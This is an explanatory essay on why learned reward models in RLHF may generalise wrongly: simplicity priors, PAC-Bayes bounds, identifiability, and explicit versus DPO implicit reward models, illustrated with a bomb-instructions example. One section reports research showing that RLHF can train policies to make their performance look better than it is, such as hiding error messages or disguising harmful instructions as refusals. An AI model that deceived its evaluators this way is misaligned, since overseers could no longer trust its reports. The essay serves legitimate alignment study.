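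Labellers' choices may not follow the Bradley–Terry model for any reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with answers a, b, c and d in which labellers prefer c to b 64% of the time, b to d 98% of the time and d to c 94% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. When labellers compare a or b with c or d, the log-odds of their choices favour a and b on average. Yet the best-fitting reward gives a and b the lower average score, even with unlimited data. Mistakes by the judges can do similar damage, and the paper on biased judges finds that the damage depends on how strongly those mistakes correlate with the features.

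The true reward may also not fit the linear model. Suppose the chatbot answers many harmless questions too, and labellers like playful answers to them. Playfulness is worth 1.5 points in a harmless answer and nothing in bomb instructions, but a weighted sum cannot express that exception. Nearly all the playful answers in the data are harmless, so the learner gives playfulness a weight close to 1.5. If cat emojis count as playful, R̂ scores the cat-emoji instructions at about 1.5 and the refusal at 1.

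Pessimism does not prevent this failure because its penalty covers only uncertainty about the weights. With enough comparisons, the penalty shrinks towards zero while the score stays wrong. Li and colleagues also warn that their own bounds could lead people to underestimate alignment errors in safety-critical uses if the linear model is wrong.

A developer can partly check coverage. With known features, they can compute κ for any answer the policy produces and see whether the comparisons provide much information about it. But the guarantee for pessimism depends on κ for the best policy's answers, and nobody knows what those are. A developer may therefore be able to show that the comparisons cover a chatbot's answers well, but not that the chatbot isn't missing much better ones.

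Fixed features are perhaps the most limiting assumption. Developers usually train the whole network when they fit a reward model, and Zhu and colleagues say they fix the features for simplicity. They also give a bound for nonlinear rewards, but it has an extra term that depends on how sharply the reward function curves as the weights change. This term does not shrink as n grows, and they leave open how to remove it. Inaccurate features cause another error. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies systems that must estimate the state they are in, and finds that mistakes in those estimates add a separate term to the error in the reward.

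Much of what the black-box analysis left open therefore now depends on φ. The theorems take as given whether the harmful styles share a feature. In a real reward model, that depends on what the network learned in pre-training and how fine-tuning changes it.

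## A preference for simple functions: the learner as a draw from a prior

When developers train the whole network, not just the weights of a linear model, it can represent almost any reward function, including the harmful ones that Fluri and colleagues construct. A safety argument therefore needs a reason to expect training to return a better one. Researchers have studied the same problem in image classification for about a decade, and one explanation they have proposed is that networks favour simple functions. On this view, training works roughly like a random draw from a prior, a probability distribution over functions that doesn't depend on the training data, and simple functions have most of the probability.

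### What image classifiers showed about worst-case bounds

Uniform convergence is a classical way to guarantee low test error. The analyst proves that, for every function a model can represent, the error on the training data is close to the error on new data from the same distribution. The analyst then doesn't need to know which of these functions the learner will return, so the approach resembles the black-box assumption. It works well when the model can represent only a limited range of functions.

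Deep networks can represent far too many functions for a bound that covers all of them to be useful. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) replaced the labels of training images with random ones and trained standard networks without changing any settings. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly. On CIFAR-10, a data set with ten kinds of image, their error on new images was about 90%, the same as guessing. Such networks trained on the true labels have low error on both the training images and new ones. A bound on the gap between these two errors that covers every function the networks can represent must also cover the networks trained on random labels, so it cannot guarantee a gap of less than about 90 points, even for networks trained on the true labels.

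Regularisation (techniques such as weight decay that discourage extreme weights) doesn't resolve the puzzle. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that networks can generalise well on true labels without regularisation, and that they mostly still fit random labels closely when it is used.

The black-box definition, applied to image classification, would allow any function with low training error. Some function always fits every training image and gets nearly every other image wrong, so every training set would count as unsafe, yet image classifiers work. I think this is the best reason to suspect that the black-box analysis is too pessimistic about reward models. But the precedent is weaker than it looks, because developers didn't need a theory of generalisation to trust an image classifier. They could test it on fresh images, whereas policy training changes the answers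 that a reward model has to score.

Uniform convergence can fail to give a useful bound even when it is restricted to the functions that gradient descent actually returns. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, construct examples with linear classifiers and neural networks. Every classifier in their restricted set has a test error below some small ε, yet the best possible uniform bound on the gap between training and test error is larger than 1 − ε. This can happen only if, for some training set the bound has to cover, the restricted set includes a classifier that does well on new data but gets nearly all of that training set wrong. The bound has to cover this classifier because gradient descent would have returned it for different training data. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) adds that uniform convergence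 might still work for gradient descent with explicit regularisation.

For reward models, therefore, it may not be enough to list the functions a learner might return and assume the worst one. The analysis also has to use how the returned function depends on the data, as algorithmic stability does, or how probable each function is.

### PAC-Bayes: a price for each function

PAC-Bayes bounds use probabilities. Before seeing the data, the analyst chooses a prior P over functions. The learner then uses n examples to produce a new distribution Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, a standard form of the bound holds for every Q at once:

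average test error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

The averages are over functions drawn from Q, and each error is a fraction between 0 and 1. The KL divergence penalizes moving away from the prior. If the learner returns a single function f, the penalty is ln(1/P(f)), so a function with high prior probability gets a small penalty. Under a prior that assigns probability 2⁻ᵇ to a function with a b-bit description, each extra bit adds 0.69 nats to the penalty.

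According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, this approach has produced non-vacuous bounds for networks of the size used on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A bound is vacuous if it allows an error of 100%, since every classifier satisfies it. Even a non-vacuous bound is hard to obtain for a large reward model. With 100,000 comparisons, δ = 0.05, and error measured as the fraction of pairs R̂ ranks wrongly, a KL term of 5,000 nats adds 0.16 to the training error. A KL term of about 200,000 nats adds 1, which makes the bound vacuous. For a network with 7 billion weights, that is 0.00003 nats per weight.

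Fine-tuning makes the problem easier because the developer can centre P on the pre-trained network, as long as the comparisons were not used to train that network. The penalty then covers only the changes made while fitting R̂.

However, even a tight bound of this kind limits only the average error on D. To see how little that helps with rare answers, suppose the developer has 10,000 answers to the bomb prompt with noise-free labels of "harmful" or "harmless", and a rule with a 20-bit description fits them all. For a rule that fits perfectly, a simpler bound applies:

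error ≤ (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / n

This limits the error to 0.0017, which is 1,700 times the frequency of the cat-emoji answer if πref writes it once in a million attempts. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 17 million answers. A 35-bit rule that also makes an exception for cat emojis gets a limit of 0.0027, so the two rules look about equally good. But a safety analysis needs the prior to predict which of them training will return.

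### Training compared with random sampling

Joar Skalse, who supervised the black-box analysis, had earlier worked on this kind of prediction. His 2023 forum post *My criticism of singular learning theory* illustrates the puzzle with two models. One would expect a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 data points to do very badly on new points, but a neural network with 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 MNIST images does well, and adding more parameters usually improves it.

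Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, a paper Skalse co-authored, compare three probabilities for a function f and a training set S:

- **Prior, P(f).** The probability that a network with random weights computes f.
- **Posterior, P_B(f|S).** The probability of f among random networks that happen to fit S perfectly. For every f that fits, this equals P(f) divided by the total prior probability of all the functions that fit.
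- **Training probability, P_SGD(f|S).** The probability that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, ends at f when it starts from random weights and stops once it fits S.

Their hypothesis is that the last two are roughly equal. Training would then give much the same result as drawing random weights again and again until a network fits the data. For two functions f and g that both fit, the data would cancel out:

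P_B(f|S) / P_B(g|S) = P(f) / P(g)

The black-box analysis leaves out the prior. Anyone who knew it could work out how likely a harmful R̂ is compared with a harmless one.

The hypothesis is plausible because many weight settings compute the same function. A review of Skalse's 2020 post *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian* describes the best settings of such a network as ridges rather than isolated peaks. Random sampling and an optimiser that starts at a random point are both more likely to find a function whose ridge fills a large part of the weight space.

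*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives a more formal argument. SGD estimates each step from a small batch of examples, which adds noise. If the noise had the same strength in every direction and at every point, SGD would follow the Langevin equation, which physicists use for particles jostled by heat. At the right temperature, this process samples weights from the Bayesian posterior. Real SGD noise isn't uniform in this way, so whether SGD behaves like posterior sampling has to be tested empirically.

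Random networks also seem to favour simple functions, meaning those that a short computer program could compute. *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* compares two ways of sorting black-and-white images. A program that checks whether the number of black pixels is even can be very short, but one that picks out an arbitrary collection of images has to contain a long list of them. The length of the shortest program that computes a function is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. If a function's prior probability halves with each extra bit of complexity, a function that needs 15 more bits than another fills a region of weight space about 33,000 times smaller.

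### What the experiments measured

Mingard and colleagues estimated the training probabilities by training many networks, typically between 10,000 and a million, on the same examples, each from a different random start. They used tasks with two classes and counted two networks as the same function if their labels matched on every test example. They estimated the posterior with Gaussian processes, which describe how infinitely wide random networks behave.

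With 100 test images there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions, and fewer than two in 10¹⁷ of them get at least 90 images right. If training chose evenly among the functions that fit the training data, a million runs would almost certainly not find one of these. The posterior probabilities instead varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the few functions with high probability had low error and low complexity. SGD mostly found these same few functions, and their frequencies correlated closely with the posterior.

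The agreement held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, on data that included images of digits, images of clothing and film reviews. It also held for several variants of SGD, including Adam. The choice of optimiser had a measurable but smaller effect. For example, changing the batch size altered the probabilities, but changing the learning rate could compensate. The paper concludes that most of the bias comes from how weights map to functions, not from anything special about SGD.

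These results are good evidence against treating the learner as a complete black box, but several things limit what they imply for reward models.

The most important is how the experiments define a function. Two networks that agree on every test example count as the same function, even if they differ on other inputs. If the test set were 10,000 answers to the bomb prompt, there would be a 99% chance that none of them used the cat-emoji style. A correct reward model and one that overrates only that style would then count as the same function, and the experiment could not measure how often training returns each. To measure that, the experiment would have to include the rare styles in the test set on purpose.

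The networks in these experiments also start from random weights, whereas a reward model starts from a pre-trained language model. What counts as simple may be very different for the two. An idea such as "harmful in any language" would be very hard to specify to a random network, but a pre-trained one may already represent it. The relevant prior would describe what small changes to the pre-trained network tend to produce, which Mingard and colleagues didn't measure.

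Preference data are also noisy. In the experiments, training stops once a network labels every training example correctly, but a reward model trained to that point would have to memorise labellers' mistakes.

Researchers disagree about how closely SGD resembles random sampling. Mingard and colleagues mention earlier work that approximated the posterior of finite networks in another way and found larger differences. One commenter on Skalse's 2023 post considers the distinction much more important than many people realise. He gives the example of networks trained on modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, as on a clock face), which sometimes memorise the answers when a general rule is available. Skalse thinks the two are close enough that the difference is not a serious problem.

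### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory might seem to provide the missing theory of the prior. The AXRP episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) describes it as a theory of Bayesian statistics broad enough to include deep networks. It concerns how many directions in the space of weights leave the loss unchanged. With more such directions, the network has fewer effective parameters and a lower value of a number called the learning coefficient. A central theorem implies that with unlimited data, the posterior concentrates on whichever regions that fit the data have the lowest learning coefficient.

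If a low learning coefficient meant a simple function, this would explain why networks favour simple functions. *My criticism of singular learning theory* argues that it need not, and gives a model with 15 parameters as a counterexample:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

The only data point is x = 1, f(x) = 1. The constant function f(x) = 1 is the simplest function that fits it. Producing it requires five parameters to multiply to exactly 1 and θ₁ to be exactly 0. Producing f(x) = x⁴ requires a particular nonzero value only for θ₁. The other four products must be 0, and each is 0 whenever any one of its factors is 0. The function x⁴ therefore has more redundant directions and a lower learning coefficient, so this learner favors the more complicated function.

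Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, largely accepted the point in the comments. He distinguished between how a model with too many parameters can generalise at all and why neural networks do so on natural data. He thought the theory comes close to answering the first question but is far from resolving the second. Another commenter thought the polynomial was a pathological case and expected the learning coefficient to track simplicity fairly well in real networks. Skalse agreed, but replied that this is an extra assumption and is not part of the theory. Patrick Forré, another co-author of the black-box analysis, suggested that studying how weights map to functions, which Skalse prefers, could itself count as part of singular learning theory.

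The theory is also limited for rare answers, because the learning coefficient depends on the loss over the training distribution. If the cat-emoji style never appears there, changing its score leaves the loss the same, so this freedom counts as redundancy and the theorem gives no direct reason to favour the correct score. If the style appears once in a million answers, training would eventually correct the score, but only after many millions of answers. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises the related objection that the theory's approximation can be very inaccurate for large networks with finite data.

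### Simple wrong rules in the bomb example

A rough calculation shows how a preference for simplicity would change the bomb example. Suppose that, among functions that fit the data equally well, training returns each one with probability proportional to 2⁻ᵇ, where b is the length of its description in bits. As before, πref refuses 99.9% of the time and writes in each of the 1,000 harmful styles once in a million answers. The bit counts are invented.

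The correct rule gives refusals a score of 1 and harmful answers a score of 0. A rule with an exception for one arbitrary style also has to specify the style, which takes about 10 bits because there are 1,000 styles. Suppose creating the exception takes another 5 bits. Each such rule has prior odds of 1 to 2¹⁵, or about 0.003%, against the correct rule. All 1,000 rules together have odds of about 3%.

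The number of styles has almost no effect on this total. With a million styles, there would be 1,000 times as many possible exceptions, but each would take about 10 more bits to specify, making it 1,000 times less likely. Under the black-box assumption, by contrast, more styles made the problem worse. Rules with two exceptions are so unlikely that they add only about 0.05% to the total.

The rule "penalise harm only in English" is wrong about hundreds of styles at once, but it is easy to describe. Suppose the company that collects the comparisons employs only English speakers and discards everything in other languages, so that this rule fits the data as well as the correct one does. If it takes only 2 bits more to describe, it is a quarter as likely to be learned as the correct rule.

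The KL penalty also protects less against such a rule. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 styles are in other languages, and both kinds of wrong R̂ assign a score of 2 to the answers they overrate. At λ = 0.1, the optimal policies are as follows.

| Reward model | Extra bits | Prior odds against the correct rule | Harmful share of the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | 0 | – | 0.000005% |
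| Exception for one arbitrary style | 15 | 3% for all 1,000 together | 2.2% |
| Harm penalised only in English | 2 | 25% | 92% |

The last column differs because πref writes the 500 overrated styles, taken together, 500 times as often as any single one of them. Multiplying the odds by the harmful share gives 0.23 for the English-only rule and less than 0.001 for the exceptions. So if learners do favour simple functions, arbitrary exceptions such as the cat-emoji error matter much less than simple rules that are systematically wrong.

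Simple wrong rules are also easier to catch if the right data exist. If the company had kept answers in other languages, about 10 of 10,000 comparisons would have paired a refusal with a harmful answer in another language. Under the English-only rule, labellers would prefer the refusal in 27% of these pairs, but they actually prefer it in 73%. Each pair provides on average 0.67 bits of evidence against the rule, so ten pairs would reduce its odds from 1 in 4 to about 1 in 400. The same 10,000 comparisons would provide almost no evidence against the cat-emoji exception, because they would probably include no answers in that style. A developer with limited money for labelling would therefore do better to look for simple rules that fit the data as well as the intended one than to collect more answers like those already in the data.

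These results depend heavily on the invented numbers. If creating an exception took 1 bit instead of 5, the exceptions would have total odds of about 50%. If it took 12, they would have about 0.02%. Kolmogorov complexity can't settle these numbers, because changing the programming language can add or remove several bits. Commenters on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* also doubted that it is the best measure of complexity for this purpose. Skalse lists finding the precise measure that each architecture favours as an open problem, and expects an answer to make behaviour outside the training distribution easier to predict. AISI's research agenda includes the related open question of which optimisers and architectures push networks towards helpful or deceptive behaviour.

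### When a simplicity prior gives a guarantee

Skalse has come closest to applying these ideas to reward learning in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), written with Alessandro Abate, another co-author of the black-box analysis. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a person's behaviour instead of from comparisons. Most of the paper assumes nothing about the learner's inductive bias, but a short section considers what happens if the bias is known.

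The argument starts from a set of likely reward functions, such as sparse ones, which are zero almost everywhere. It requires three things:

1. The true reward belongs to the set with probability 1 − δ.
2. The learner returns a member of the set whenever one fits the data.
3. Within the set, any reward that fits the data is equivalent to the true one for the purpose at hand, even if the learner's model of human behaviour is somewhat wrong.

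The learned reward is then equivalent to the true one with probability at least 1 − δ.

The first requirement concerns people's values rather than neural networks. A learner that prefers simple functions is useful only if the true reward is also simple by the same measure. In the bomb example it may well be, since "never explain how to make a bomb" is a short rule. Judgements about medical advice or satire may have many real exceptions, and a learner that strongly prefers simplicity would tend to miss them. The third requirement depends on what can be learned from the data, so it can fail however strongly the learner prefers simplicity.

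### Rewards that no amount of data can identify

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions still fit equally well given unlimited data. The answer varies with the kind of data. Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the developer uses the reward.

For instance, suppose a developer learns a reward function only from a person who always picks the best answer, and who always refuses the bomb request. Every reward function that ranks the refusal highest fits this behaviour, whether it gives harmful answers 0 or 0.99. This ambiguity is harmless if the policy simply maximises R̂. But with a KL penalty of λ = 0.1, a policy trained on the reward function with 0.99 would still give harmful answers about 0.09% of the time, almost as often as πref. Comparisons with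 Bradley–Terry noise reduce the ambiguity, because how often labellers choose the worse answer reveals the size of the reward gap.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that a preference for simplicity cannot always resolve such ambiguity. Their paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, is among the outside work that *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* highlights. They describe a person's behaviour as the result of a reward function and a planner. The planner is the procedure that turns the reward into actions, and it includes any biases and mistakes. Observers see only the behaviour and have to infer both the reward function and the planner.

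Many pairs of planner and reward explain the same behaviour equally well. One pair combines a perfectly rational planner with a reward for doing exactly what the person does. Another combines a planner that ignores rewards and reproduces the behaviour with a reward that is always zero. These explanations are useless but very short, since each needs only a description of the behaviour plus a small fixed amount. No pair can be much shorter than that, because any pair that produces the behaviour is a description of it. A true account of the person's values and biases therefore has no real advantage in simplicity over the useless ones, and it may well be longer.

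The bomb example has a similar problem. Labellers prefer the refusal 73% of the time. The usual explanation is that they value refusals more and follow the Bradley–Terry model. But they might instead value bomb instructions more and follow a reversed Bradley–Terry model, in which people tend to choose the answer they value less. Both explanations predict every choice with the same probability. If reversing the model takes one extra bit, the second explanation is half as probable as the first under the prior, and even a billion comparisons would not change that ratio. RLHF avoids this problem because developers assume from the start that labellers tend to choose what they value. Neither the data nor the network's preference for simplicity provides this assumption.

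Reversed labellers are far-fetched, but labellers often can't see everything. Leon Lang, who also co-wrote the black-box analysis, and his colleagues studied this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). In their model, evaluators judge what they believe happened, based on partial observations. The researchers prove that under certain conditions, RLHF produces policies that make their performance look better than it is, or that put effort into impressing the evaluator to the detriment of the task. A coding assistant does the first when it hides error messages.

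In this situation, more data can favour a simple wrong rule. Suppose some answers open with a polite refusal but hide the instructions in a form that labellers don't notice, so labellers choose at random between these answers and plain refusals. The rule "reward whatever looks like a refusal" correctly predicts that they will choose the answer with hidden instructions 50% of the time, whereas the correct rule predicts 27%. Each comparison therefore provides on average 0.17 bits of evidence against the correct rule. If the correct rule started with a 2-bit advantage, 12 comparisons would cancel it, and after 100 the wrong rule would be about 40,000 times more likely than the correct one.

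A developer could try to correct for this by modelling what labellers can see. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes recovers the true return up to a constant, but in other realistic cases some ambiguity always remains. If labellers can never tell the hidden instructions from a plain refusal, their choices carry no information about how bad the hidden instructions are. R̂'s score for those instructions then depends entirely on the learner's prior.

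## Gradient training followed step by step: explicit and implicit reward models

A prior over functions describes where training tends to end up, but not how it gets there. For a reward model built from a language model, one can calculate how training on a single comparison changes the score of an answer that is not in the data. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does this for explicit and implicit reward models. Both can start from the same language model and train on the same comparisons with the same loss. They differ only in how they compute the score, yet they generalise very differently to unfamiliar wordings.

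### Two ways to get a score from a language model

As a language model reads a prompt and an answer, it produces a hidden representation h at each token, a long list of numbers that encodes the text so far. An explicit reward model, the usual kind in RLHF, multiplies the representation of the complete text by a trained vector u:

R̂(s, a) = u · h(s, a)

An implicit reward model has no extra layer. Its score depends on how far training has raised the probability of the answer:

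R̂(s, a) = β · log(π(a|s) / πref(a|s))

Here π is the language model in training, πref is a copy from before training, and β is a fixed positive number. This formula is the exponential formula for the KL-penalised policy, solved for R̂ with β in place of λ. π is therefore already the optimal policy for its own implicit reward, so fitting that reward to comparisons also produces the policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, uses this fact to skip the separate policy step. Developers can also use the implicit reward like any other reward model, for example to label new pairs of answers for another round of DPO.

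*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) had already found that DPO's implicit reward generalises less well than an explicit reward model. This was puzzling because the two are so similar.

### What one training step does to an unseen answer

Suppose a labeller preferred answer a⁺ to answer a⁻. A training step moves the weights a short distance, set by the learning rate η, in the direction that most reduces the loss on this comparison. To keep the calculation simple, Razin and colleagues hold the hidden representations fixed, so the explicit model learns only u. One step then adds ηg · (h(a⁺) − h(a⁻)) to u, where g is the probability that R̂ currently gives to the opposite choice. The score of any other answer b changes by

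ΔR̂(b) = ηg · h(b) · (h(a⁺) − h(a⁻))

The words of b affect its score only through its representation, h(b). If h(b) is closer to the preferred answer's representation than to the rejected answer's, b's score rises, even if b shares no words with either answer.

In the implicit model, the step changes the unembedding matrix, which converts each representation into probabilities for the next token. The change in the score of b is now a sum over pairs of tokens, one from b and one from a training answer. For the preferred answer, the sum is

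ηgβ² · Σ ρ · h(text before the token in b) · h(text before the token in a⁺)

The same kind of sum for a⁻ is subtracted from it, and terms in η² are ignored. The weight ρ depends on the two tokens:

ρ = (1 if they are the same token, otherwise 0) − p − q + m

- p is the probability of b's token at that point in the training answer.
- q is the probability of the training answer's token at that point in b.
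- m is the overlap between the two sets of next-token probabilities, found by multiplying them token by token and adding up the products.

If the tokens are the same, ρ is positive, and the term works much as it does in the explicit model. If they differ, ρ can be negative, and it usually is when each token would have been a likely substitute for the other. With "yes" and "sure", for example, making one more likely takes probability away from the other. Training on a preferred answer can therefore lower the score of its paraphrase.

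The bomb example shows the difference if we add a refusal in Welsh as a second good answer and take bomb instructions in Welsh as one of the rare styles. The data contains only one comparison, in which the labeller preferred the English refusal to English instructions. For the explicit model, suppose that every representation has length 1 and that h(a) · h(b) is 0.9 for two answers with the same meaning and 0.2 for a refusal and a set of instructions. For the implicit model, treat each answer as a single token, with a probability of 99.9% for the English refusal and one in a million for the English instructions. The table gives the change in each score after one step. Each column leaves out a constant factor, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

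| Answer | Explicit model | Implicit model |
|---|---|---|
| English refusal (preferred) | +0.8 | +0.001 |
| English instructions (rejected) | −0.8 | −1.999 |
| Welsh refusal (not in the data) | +0.7 | −0.999 |
| Welsh instructions (not in the data) | −0.7 | −0.999 |

The explicit model learns almost as much about the Welsh answers as about the English ones. In the implicit model, both Welsh answers fall by the same amount, so the comparison doesn't change which one ranks higher.

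### The theorem on unseen tokens

Theorem 2 of Razin and colleagues shows that this tie never breaks, however long training continues. It assumes that the representations stay fixed, that every training answer is one token long, and that both kinds of model are able to rank every training pair correctly. With a small enough learning rate, both then reach zero training loss in the limit. For pairs of one-token answers that never appear in the training data, the results are as follows:

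- **The implicit model** ranks them with an accuracy of exactly 50% throughout training, the same as guessing.
- **The explicit model** eventually ranks correctly at least those pairs that the max-margin separator ranks correctly. This separator is the shortest vector u that scores every preferred training answer at least 1 point above the rejected one.

The proof for the implicit model relies on each token having its own row in the unembedding matrix. If a token is never a training answer, the gradient for its row is zero. The representations are fixed, so the token's logit, the raw score that determines its probability, doesn't change. The probabilities of two unseen tokens can still change, but only by the same factor, so their implicit rewards stay equal.

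The result for the explicit model is conditional, because the model will rank unseen answers wrongly if their representations lie on the wrong side of the separator. The result for the implicit model applies only to new answers, not new prompts. Im and Li (2024), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, proved under similar conditions that implicit models can generalise well to new prompts if the answers are the same as in training.

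The only good answer in the original bomb example is in the data, so Theorem 2 does not cover the ranking that matters there. In the table, the English refusal gains a lead of 1 over the Welsh instructions in the implicit model, and it would gain the same lead over the cat-emoji answer, so the implicit model need not overrate any harmful style. But the English refusal also gains the same lead over the Welsh refusal, because the implicit model has learned to rank one familiar answer above everything unfamiliar.

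This becomes a problem when the policy has to answer in Welsh. Suppose πref then refuses 90% of the time and gives instructions 10% of the time. If both answers score the same, training with a KL penalty leaves the share of harmful answers at 10%. An explicit reward model that has learned to score the English refusal 1 point above the English instructions will, with the similarities assumed above, score the Welsh refusal 0.875 points above the Welsh instructions. At λ = 0.1, that difference reduces the harmful share to about 0.002%.

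### Judging answers without being able to write them

Some researchers had suggested another reason for the weakness of implicit models. An implicit model gives an answer a higher score by making it more probable, so it might have to learn to write good answers, which is often harder than recognising them.

Razin and colleagues prove that this is not necessary. An implicit model can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one even if the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). Their experiments use β = 0.01, so a lead of 0.01, which is enough for a perfect ranking, is possible with growth by a factor of no more than about 2.7. If the starting model solves a problem once in a million attempts, the trained model could rank every correct answer above every incorrect one and still solve the problem less than three times in a million.

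The researchers tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but generally hard to find. Starting from the language model Pythia 1B, they trained both kinds of reward model on 1,000 networks of ten points each. On 200 new networks, the explicit model's accuracy was 0.980 and the implicit model's was 0.993. Yet when they sampled one route per network from the implicit model, it produced no correct cycles, even for the networks it had trained on.

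Two other differences between the models also failed to explain the gap. An implicit model uses the representations of all the tokens in an answer, while an explicit model uses only the last one, and only the implicit model subtracts the log-probability under πref. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, changing either feature did not remove the gap.

### Paraphrases, translations, mathematics and code

In a small controlled test, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether a language model agrees with a statement. The preferred answers agreed ("In my view, the answer is yes") and the rejected ones disagreed ("My judgement: no"). Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these answers perfectly, including on new prompts. When the researchers replaced the answers with paraphrases such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models still ranked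 every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly.

That is far worse than the 50% in Theorem 2, which covers only one-token answers. In longer answers the negative weights need not cancel, so training can reverse the ranking of paraphrases. The preferred and rejected answers in the training data also always opened with different phrases, so a model could have used a shortcut and fitted every comparison from the opening words alone. The explicit models had the same shortcut, and whatever they learned from it carried over to the new wordings.

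The larger experiment used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The researchers trained both kinds of reward model on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public collection of chat data. They used three random seeds for each language model, which gave 18 matched pairs. Both kinds fitted the training data about equally well, with average loss below 0.04 and accuracy above 99.3%.

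The wording tests used UltraFeedback test answers that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French and Spanish. The other tests came from two public benchmarks, RewardBench and RewardMATH. In the table, one model wins if its accuracy is more than one percentage point higher than the other's.

| Test set | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy | Explicit wins | Ties | Implicit wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
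| UltraFeedback, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 72.2% | 16.7% | 11.1% |
| Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 88.9% | 11.1% | 0% |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% | 22.2% | 0% | 77.8% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 38.9% | 22.2% | 38.9% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 0% | 27.8% | 72.2% |

The explicit models did better on every version of the chat data, as the theory suggests, but they also lost 7 to 11 points when the wording or language changed. The implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave explaining this to future work.

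Training on mathematics instead of chat reversed the ranking on the RewardBench mathematics test. After training on chat, the implicit models had been 22 points ahead. After training on 1,000 comparisons from RewardMATH, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%, even though both kinds had an accuracy of 97% on new comparisons from RewardMATH. Which design is more accurate therefore depends on how the new answers differ from the training data.

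In a third design, the reward is the probability that a language model replies "Yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. This design behaved much like the explicit models, scoring 66.7% on the paraphrases after chat training and 91.8% on RewardBench mathematics after mathematics training.

Other evidence is consistent with this but less well controlled. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences, an implicit reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 55% on average, while four explicit models of similar size scored between 62% and 70%. The models had different training data, so the difference in design may not fully explain the gap.

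### What the black-box assumption discards

The mathematics results are stronger evidence against the black-box assumption than the chat results. After chat training, the explicit models were 10 points better on new comparisons from the training distribution, so a developer who measured only the error on D would have noticed a difference. After mathematics training, the two kinds of model were equally accurate on D but 47 points apart on a related test.

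The black-box classification of D omits this difference, but a developer can act on it. If the policy is likely to drift into new phrasings or languages, an explicit model seems better. Developers can also compare designs with little effort before training a policy, by testing them on a labelled test set that a language model has reworded. The old labels still apply if the meaning stays the same. Razin and colleagues checked 40 of their paraphrases by hand and judged 39 valid.

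An explicit reward model's generalisation also depends on the representations it inherits from its starting language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained explicit reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical comparisons, loss and settings. They had the models score single words as answers to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement and freedom relatively high, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about love and relationships relatively high.

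With about 77,000 comparisons, this gap narrowed early in training and then stayed roughly constant. Removing most of it took about 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then, reward models based on a third family, Qwen, differed from the other two. In the bomb example, the starting model might also determine whether a reward model scores instructions in Welsh the same way as instructions in English. But Christian and colleagues did not test harmful answers, and a difference in values between two reward models does not show which is closer to the true reward.

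None of this makes an unsafe D safe under the black-box definition. To base a guarantee on the reward model's design, an analyst would have to prove that training with that design cannot return a harmful reward model, or does so only with small probability.

### How far the theory reaches

The one-step formulas are far from such a proof. In the experiments, all the weights changed during training, including those that produce the representations. This adds terms to both formulas that depend on the network's architecture and are hard to interpret. The experiments still came out largely as the formulas suggest, so these terms probably do not cancel the effect. The formulas explain why one design tends to handle new wordings better than another, but they do not predict the score a particular training run will produce for a particular answer after thousands of steps. That score can also vary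 with the random seed.

The experiments measure ranking accuracy, but high ranking accuracy doesn't guarantee low regret any more than low average error does. For example, an R̂ that overrates only the cat-emoji answer still ranks the refusal above 99.9% of the harmful styles. GPT-4.1 produced the paraphrases in the experiments by ordinary rewording, whereas policy training searches for whatever R̂ overrates. Neither high nor low accuracy in the table carries over to the bomb prompt, because most chat comparisons are presumably much harder to judge than a refusal against bomb instructions.

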